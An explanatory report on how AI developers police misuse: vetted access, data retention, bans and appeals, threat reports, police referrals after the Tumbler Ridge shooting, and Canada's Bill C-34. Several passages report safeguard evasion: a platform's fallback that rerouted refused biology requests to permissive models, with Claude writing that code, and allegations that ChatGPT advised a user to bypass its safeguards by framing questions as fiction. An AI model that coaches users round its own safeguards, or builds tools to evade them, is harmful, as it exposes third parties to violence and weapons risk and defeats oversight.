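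Anthropic has widened access in stages. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of security professionals and companies that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. Participants could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add more American and international partners. The government also helped set up the life sciences programme and enrol its first participants. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes.

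This approach works best for people at established organisations. A freelance security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign laboratory may have an equally good reason to use Mythos but find it harder to prove. Even verified credentials have not always been enough. In August, Anthropic offered discounted accounts to academic scientists after verifying them, but limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus models because it considered their work too risky to allow without a separate programme.

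Developers can also offer a capability without giving users the whole model. Business customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors changes and tracks fixes. This lets a company find weaknesses in its own software without getting a general assistant that will write attacks. It is a good compromise for routine defence, but it won't help penetration testers, who have to show that an exploit works.

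### Privacy and data retention

To look for patterns across conversations, a developer must keep data that some customers want deleted. Before June 2026, eligible businesses could use Anthropic's best models under zero data retention, meaning the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Automated checks could still examine each exchange, but Anthropic kept no exchanges to compare later.

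With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of conversations with all models of that capability, including when customers use them through a cloud provider. Consumer accounts did not change because the company already kept their conversations. Anthropic says it will not train on the newly retained business data. Its staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

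These limits were not enough for many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses, which have their own duties of confidentiality. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. Any flags go to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide people to review them.

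That arrangement makes sense for catching a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password, since the customer wants to know about both. It looks weaker if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, because the people reviewing the flags would work for them.

OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that will look for patterns across related interactions, while OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, so it does not rely entirely on customers to monitor their own use. But its staff cannot read the conversation before deciding unless the customer chooses to share it. A customer doing legitimate security research may therefore have to reveal confidential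 work to show that it did nothing wrong.

OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central privacy claim before the company published the technical details, which it planned to do in September. Anthropic's alternative was still in private beta in November, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention while they wait for it. During that time, Anthropic cannot run the long-term checks on their traffic that were its stated reason for keeping data.

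## From a flagged account to a ban: review, appeals and threat reports

A person should read what a user wrote before a company bans that user for planning violence, because most flags on rare kinds of misuse are false alarms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how the company carries out this review.

### What happens after a flag

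Automated tools usually start the process, though OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company also acts on reports from users and outsiders. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. A question about how quickly a stab wound kills may come from a crime novelist, and earlier messages will often make that clear. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. Reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user data.

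OpenAI investigates more deeply the small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Investigators can judge a user dangerous even if the user hasn't named all three of a target, a method and a time. If the threat to others looks imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police.

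OpenAI does not list the criteria in this description or say how long each stage takes, so outsiders can see the steps but can't judge how well reviewers apply the criteria.

Anthropic has published more about how it measures severity, at least for hacking. Its report *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives risk scores to the users of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. The number of different techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to severity, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used a chat window or the API made no difference. How much of the operation an attacker had automated was more informative. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, similar to many medium-risk cases, but got the maximum score of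 100 because the model carried out most of the attack by itself. Because the scores cover only accounts that had already been banned, they don't show how Anthropic's reviewers rank live cases.

Google's threat reporting focuses on the outcome of misuse cases. The company disables malicious users' accounts and projects and uses what it learns to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

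The mildest sanction is a warning. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, since one account may serve thousands of people. If a few students ask a homework app for something forbidden, Anthropic may not warn the app's maker until the account's total passes a threshold.

A company can also slow an account down, restrict its features or suspend it temporarily. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if individual members have done nothing wrong. Those members can ask for a review.

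A ban is meant to be permanent. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to help commit violence, and that it aims to revoke access as soon as it finds a bannable offence. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. People banned from its consumer plans can still log in to delete their account or export their data, though the violation may limit what they can export.

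Bans often fail to keep determined people out because new accounts are easy to get. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that someone had created with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Its logins came through proxies (intermediary servers that hide a user's location) shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using Claude through it.

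Attackers also use other people's access. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider then has to cut off the key without treating its owner as the attacker. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned a year after OpenAI first wrote about it and also made videos with other companies' AI tools.

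Checking every user's identity documents would make it harder for banned users to return, but it would place a heavy burden on hundreds of millions of people to keep out a small number, many of whom can buy stolen identities.

### Appeals

Banned ChatGPT and Claude users can appeal. Claude users log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the rules, reviews the case again. OpenAI also reviews its own decisions. Users in the EU have somewhat more protection. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to an internal complaints procedure and out-of-court dispute settlement, which the EU's law on online services provides for.

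In June 2026, OpenAI deactivated some accounts by mistake. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, a forum post by a paying user, says that they lost their account without a warning email, appealed, and five days after the deactivation received a standard rejection that ruled out further requests. When rvarella complained about unexplained rejections in *Account Deactivated*, on the same forum, a reply confirmed that a known issue had caused the mistaken deactivations and told people who were still locked out to open a support ticket.

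The first user may be wrong about why they lost the account. But if the error caused the ban, OpenAI rejected an appeal against a ban it had imposed by accident, which suggests that nobody looked closely at the case.

### What the ban figures count

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 update. The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost AI accounts.

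| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase. It may have had far more users, or far more fake accounts. The totals also count a person who signed up from an unsupported country the same as someone who wrote ransomware. In 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also covered the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so the older and newer totals may not be comparable.

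People cannot have read conversations from each of the 11.4 million banned accounts. At five minutes per account, that would take 950,000 hours, or about a thousand reviewers working full time for six months. Most of the bans must have been automatic or made in bulk.

The 11% covers only bans that were appealed, and only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts if every other ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Still, some innocent people will have given up without appealing.

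The totals don't show how many people were behind the accounts, how many users got a warning or a suspension, or how long appeals took.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures on child safety and government requests for data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching images against known abuse material. The gap is weak evidence of which service has the worse problem, because it also depends on how many people use each service, how many images they upload and how thoroughly each company checks for abuse material.

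The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detailed reports in a standard format, but these are easy to misread. OpenAI files warnings under suspensions of service, so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. If it removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. It calculates the median response time for a broad category by taking the median of the subcategory medians, so a subcategory with three reports counts as much as one with three thousand.

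Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. It includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic notes that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The law's templates cover content that people post or report, but most misuse of a chatbot happens in conversations that no other user sees. Neither company's EU figures are a good measure of how much misuse it stopped.

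### How investigators find the rest of an operation

A reviewer handling one account may not notice that forty others belong to the same group. Threat-intelligence teams look for those connections by comparing login trails, prompts and documents, and by checking what users wrote against events outside the platform. Once they find the related accounts, the company can ban them together so that the operators can't switch to ones that still work.

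Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad. The official wrote about faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and OpenAI's investigators found that rumours of that death had spread online in 2023. The official also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking her appeared anyway. OpenAI banned the user, but the ban did not affect the hundreds of other people and thousands of fake social media accounts that seemed to be involved.

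Anthropic's September report describes a case that began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators kept looking into the case after the block because the application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military institute.

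They traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were writing. Its developers had bought their own access to Claude through unofficial resellers. They had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

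Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. It shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Researchers on the platform kept reaching Claude through services with zero data retention. Claude also wrote much of the code that redirected biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic published the case in September and was still banning connected accounts at the time.

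The investigation uncovered far more than the classifier had, but the bans were mostly a short interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that similar research could lead to better vaccines, and outsiders can't examine the evidence that made it suspect something worse. The company also uses its biology cases to argue for data retention and vetted access, two policies it had already adopted. This case does support retention, since the platform chose a zero-retention service to avoid scrutiny.

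Sometimes the first lead comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The accounts very likely came from Cambodia, and their users ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. OpenAI banned the network, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and published its findings on 31 July. Some users had kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and others had discussed escape attempts. Some of the people OpenAI banned may therefore have been trafficking victims whom the gang had forced to run its scams, but OpenAI could not tell which ones.

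### What threat reports show about misuse

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025), published in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods and did not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The reports from 2026 are more worrying. In May, Google identified its first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) that Google believed they had developed with AI. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. One Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild any that was detectable.

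Models improved a great deal over that year, so attackers probably did change how they use them. But the reports can't show how common such attacks are, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

Even Anthropic's study of 832 accounts has this problem. The share of attackers the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. But the study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. If Anthropic's investigators got better at documenting complicated attacks, the share could have risen without any change in the attackers.

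Outsiders can see the posts in influence operations, which makes these cases a useful check on the more dramatic ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the operation that OpenAI banned in August 2026 reached almost nobody. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the think tank's website, 34 were copies of real academics' work. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers a campaign in Latin America that OpenAI rated five on a six-level scale of impact. OpenAI had never rated an operation that high before, and it based the rating on evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

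The operators' own records are unreliable evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI found that the people behind the Latin American campaign had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved, presumably to impress bosses or clients.

Investigators are also more likely to catch careless people. An official who keeps a diary of secret operations in ChatGPT is much easier to find than one who asks for an occasional translation. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't appear in threat reports unless they also use a monitored service. The reports therefore probably make the average case look more dramatic than it is and leave out many of the most careful attackers.

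The company publishing a threat report may also have a stake in its subject. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Chinese accounts had used ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to data centres. Clubic's *Des messages anti-IA générés avec ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI is itself spending billions on data centres, and that OpenAI had measured no engagement outside the operators' own networks. The findings may be accurate, but the report linked foreign interference that had almost no audience to a domestic movement that OpenAI would like to weaken.

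### How companies share what they find

A user banned by one company may move to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) illustrates this movement between models with an influence operation that Anthropic had already exposed. Companies therefore often contact each other directly. When Anthropic found a studio in China running more than 20 deceptive dating apps, it told the other AI providers whose models the studio was using. It also told Apple and Google how the apps avoided detection during app store review, and published some of the studio's web domains so that anyone could block them.

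The Frontier Model Forum runs a more formal channel. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. As Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, what they share must fall into one of three categories:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
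- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. A romance scam run through ordinary ChatGPT accounts would probably not qualify under that wording, so companies still need their direct contacts.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. The Forum, which its members fund, says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements but gives no numbers. The information-sharing agreement leaves out companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, where a banned user might go next.

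Competition law is one reason the agreement is so narrow. Six rivals could appear to be colluding if they exchanged confidential information about their products or agreed to cut off the same customer. Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public.

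Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Competitors can learn where a product is weak from a report of a new jailbreak, and plaintiffs or regulators could use the report against the company. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report an incident. That concern is reasonable for early warnings and near misses, but it would be a poor excuse for keeping a serious incident from the authorities.

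Wider sharing would also make mistakes more harmful to users. If one company wrongly links someone to a criminal network and passes the details on, that person could lose accounts at several companies, and a successful appeal at the first would not necessarily restore the others.

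## When developers report users to the police

Users may lose an account if a developer passes their details to another company, but officers may turn up at their door if it passes them to the police. User data reaches the authorities in four ways. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, courts and agencies demand records, police ask for data in emergencies, and developers sometimes contact the police on their own initiative. Developers have the most discretion over voluntary referrals, which became a public controversy after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

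### Four routes to the authorities

Developers file far more child-protection reports than any other kind. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children reviews them and sends them on to the police. The 126,597 reports that OpenAI filed from January to June 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content. According to an earlier OpenAI child safety report, each one may include information about the user and the child as well as the material itself. The total doesn't show how many users were involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person or one image, and it also counts follow-up reports.

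Police and other agencies can also demand records through legal process. A non-content request, such as a subpoena, seeks account details like the user's name and email address. A content request seeks the conversations themselves. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests. Six months later, the numbers of requests had risen to 620 non-content and 146 content.

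In an emergency, police can ask a company for data without first getting a court order. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. Police may ask about someone who has no account or fail to show that there is an emergency, so the low number of disclosures doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI was obstructive.

A company makes a law enforcement referral when it contacts the police on its own initiative, for example after an OpenAI reviewer reads a threat that the police don't know about. If detectives searching for a missing teenager ask OpenAI for her recent messages, that is an emergency request.

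| Route | Who starts it | OpenAI's figures, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection reports | OpenAI, under a legal duty | 126,597 reports |
| Legal demands | Police, courts or other agencies | 620 non-content and 146 content requests |
| Emergency disclosures | Police or other agencies | 28 requests |
| Referrals | OpenAI, by choice | No figure for these months; more than 200 from July to September |

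### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

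According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees read this as a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users failed to catch. Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people to open new accounts after a deactivation. Because of the ban, OpenAI lost track of someone it had considered reporting, and the police still knew nothing about the messages.

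On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. OpenAI found the second account after her name became public and shared it with the police.

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after a meeting with four federal ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals and would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

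Seven lawsuits by victims' families became public on 29 April, the day after OpenAI published its account of how it handles violent users. British Columbia sued on 21 September. By then there were 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province and the local school district are suing OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco for negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want OpenAI to change ChatGPT and to pay for a new school, among other costs.

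OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban, the decision not to refer the user to police and the second account. Much of the rest is still allegation. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that ChatGPT reinforced her violent thinking. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting but refused to show them to provincial officials, who had not seen them when the province sued. Days later, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the user to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

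The complaint also asserts that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That claim is fair, but nobody can show that a call would have prevented it. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found nothing they could act on. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, supports tighter regulation of chatbots but warns against assuming that a report would certainly have stopped the shooting.

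### How OpenAI changed its threshold

In 2025, OpenAI said it could report a user if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it looked for credible and imminent planning, and a plan usually has a target, a means and a time. Under the more flexible criteria O'Leary described, a case can qualify for reporting without these details if OpenAI still sees an imminent and credible risk of violence.

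Suppose a user writes for a week about wanting to shoot people at school, but never names the school, mentions having a gun or picks a day. A reviewer looking for a plan would not find one. Under the newer criteria, the reviewer can ask a behavioural expert to assess the messages, and OpenAI can report the user if the risk seems serious enough.

This should reduce the number of attackers OpenAI misses, but it will also increase reports about harmless people. A specific target, weapon and date are some of the best evidence for distinguishing someone preparing an attack from an angry teenager or a novelist. Without them, reviewers have to rely more on tone and persistence, which are easier to misread. OpenAI hasn't published its detailed criteria, so outsiders can't estimate how many mistakes of either kind to expect.

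OpenAI kept the word "imminent" when it made the change, which is odd because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who had foreseen the attack could hardly have called it imminent in June 2025. If OpenAI would report that account today, it must either be reading the word very loosely or caring more about whether a threat is credible than about when the user might act.

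O'Leary said the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months" before her letter, so it probably started before the shooting. But a looser threshold helps only with new cases unless the company reopens old ones, and she did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the stricter test. Such a review might have brought the June case back to the company's attention while there was still time to act.

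Even a target and a weapon in the conversation don't always make it clear whether to report a user. In summer 2025, staff from several OpenAI departments met to discuss about ten cases and agree on criteria. The company had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing a school shooting, even though he had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. He called it fantasy, and the employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal knew of no violence by him since. The lack of known violence doesn't show whether OpenAI judged him correctly or was lucky.

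### The arguments over reporting more people

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a mistaken referral can be frightening and humiliating, but a missed attacker may kill several people. The police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as whether the person has made threats before or has access to a gun. OpenAI has acknowledged that police, families and others bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach". On this view, a company with serious worries about a user should tell the police, who are better placed to find out whether the threat is real. OpenAI's investigators reportedly wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then typical.

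OpenAI's lawyers argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman. Their argument also applies to users the company never reports. To find additional cases below the old threshold, OpenAI's staff have to read more private conversations, and because real attacks are so rare, most of the users whose conversations they read will have done nothing wrong.

The company also pointed to the distress that police arriving unannounced may cause a young person and their family. A visit can be dangerous if the officers expect an armed attacker and find a teenager in the middle of a breakdown. Bruno argues that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. Officers who had followed up dozens of false alarms might also take less care over the next report.

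Reporting users to the police may also discourage people from asking for help. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts that frighten them, and ChatGPT may be able to calm them down or direct them to a professional. If they expect a police visit, they may tell no one. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because people who don't confide in a chatbot leave no record.

OpenAI has been more cautious about involving the police when users are a danger only to themselves. In September 2025, The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. In May 2026, the company announced Trusted Contact, which lets users nominate someone for OpenAI to contact if they discuss self-harm in a way that raises serious concern, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted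 Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026). This is a good alternative to the police when only the user is in danger. It would work less well for threats against others, because the contact might be the intended victim or might want to protect the user from the police.

Missing a real attack does more harm than making a false report. On balance, that is a good reason to accept more false reports than OpenAI did in 2025, at least where the threat is mass violence. It doesn't justify reporting every violent fantasy to the police, and the argument weakens if most of the additional reports turn out to be useless.

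### Why looking can increase liability

British Columbia wants compensation for what it calls "not just foreseeable but known harm". It can say "known" because OpenAI scanned the conversations, had people read them and discussed what to do. Without that review, the province would have found it much harder to argue that the company knew about the danger. A privacy policy in force at the time allowed but did not require OpenAI to share data with the authorities to protect the public, and the company had a record of how it decided whether to do so.

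Unfortunately, this could discourage other developers from monitoring their users carefully. Monitoring creates evidence that a plaintiff can use if the company makes the wrong decision, and a company that reads nothing can plead ignorance. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend monitoring less or deleting conversations sooner.

Still, ignorance would not protect a company from every claim. British Columbia also argues that ChatGPT was a defective product. Part of its complaint concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, which allegedly instructed ChatGPT to assume that users had good intentions. That claim is about the product's design, so it doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the conversations. If courts accept such claims, companies will face liability for what their models say even if they don't review conversations, whereas accepting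 only claims based on what a company knew would reward companies for reviewing less.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals from July to September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the announcement. The company gave no earlier figure, but the Wall Street Journal's range of 15 to 30 a year allows a rough comparison. More than 200 a quarter is an annual rate of at least 800, about 27 to 53 times the newspaper's figures. Its sources may have counted differently, and OpenAI has probably also become better at finding threats. Still, user growth is unlikely to explain an increase that large, and the looser criteria probably account for much of it.

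OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against particular people, or how many led to arrests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check the total. The increase shows that the company is reporting many more people, but not whether it has become better at identifying the dangerous ones.

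OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police allege that the farmer spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

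If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. He must have entered custody around 20 June, so OpenAI made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that was a serious omission, because the replies could show whether the model had suggested part of the plan or whether the conversation was fiction. Investigators should have both sides of a conversation before they arrest someone over it.

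OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples, policy changes and supporting data. OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and Rijo points out that the company will decide which findings are "meaningful". The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat. OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened in each case, and without that information it can't know whether its threshold for referrals is too low.

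The company also announced milder measures. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Telling a parent is often a better first step than sending the police. Ending a conversation is less certain to help, because the user may cool off or may continue on another, unmonitored service.

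### Canada's proposed law

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), companies would have to publish a digital safety plan describing any procedure they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use that procedure. They would also have to direct users who talk about harming themselves or others to human support. A new Digital Safety Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and a court could impose larger fines for offences.

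Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that the bill leaves the public to judge from the published policies and statistics whether a company reports enough. That would improve on OpenAI's voluntary report, because OpenAI could no longer leave out the number of referrals. People could also compare OpenAI's procedure with those of other developers. However, the overview warns that published plans could help plaintiffs bring class actions if a company's measures fail. As with monitoring, a company might therefore promise as little as it can.

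The bill would probably cover the best-known chatbots. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds that ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet four of the five parts of the definition. The fifth is that users could make the system simulate a lasting human-like relationship, even if the developer didn't intend that use. The rules would apply only to services that also have enough users or pose a significant enough risk.

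Some critics think the bill goes too far. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects to making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, and argues that vague duties backed by large fines will push them to be overcautious. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association similarly fears that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines. The government's official review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

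Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, thinks Bill C-34 doesn't go far enough. She wants changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes that their products encourage. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks the existing offences are adequate when combined with the bill, and expects its new duties to make these cases easier to argue in court.

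Parliament has not passed the bill. A House of Commons committee was still studying it in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has said he is open to "reasonable" changes, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The bill then has to pass the House and the Senate, and later regulations will set many details, including how many users a service needs before the rules apply.

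## Reporting flaws in models and vulnerabilities found by models

Software companies have long handled outsiders' reports of flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the responsible company privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed time. AI developers have adopted this practice for flaws in their own models. They now also follow it when they report flaws to others, because their models find thousands of security holes in other people's software.

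### How software security handles a report

Suppose a researcher installs a hospital's patient-portal software on her own computer and finds that it shows medical records to someone who hasn't logged in. She sends the software's maker a private report with the affected version and the steps to reproduce the problem. The maker acknowledges the report, and one of its engineers follows the steps to check that the flaw is real. The engineer then rates its severity, usually on an industry scale from 0 to 10, to help the company decide how soon to work on it. Once the company releases a fix (a patch), it publishes an advisory telling hospitals to install it. The flaw usually gets an identifier called a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

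Two international standards describe how a company should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the vulnerabilities between those two steps.

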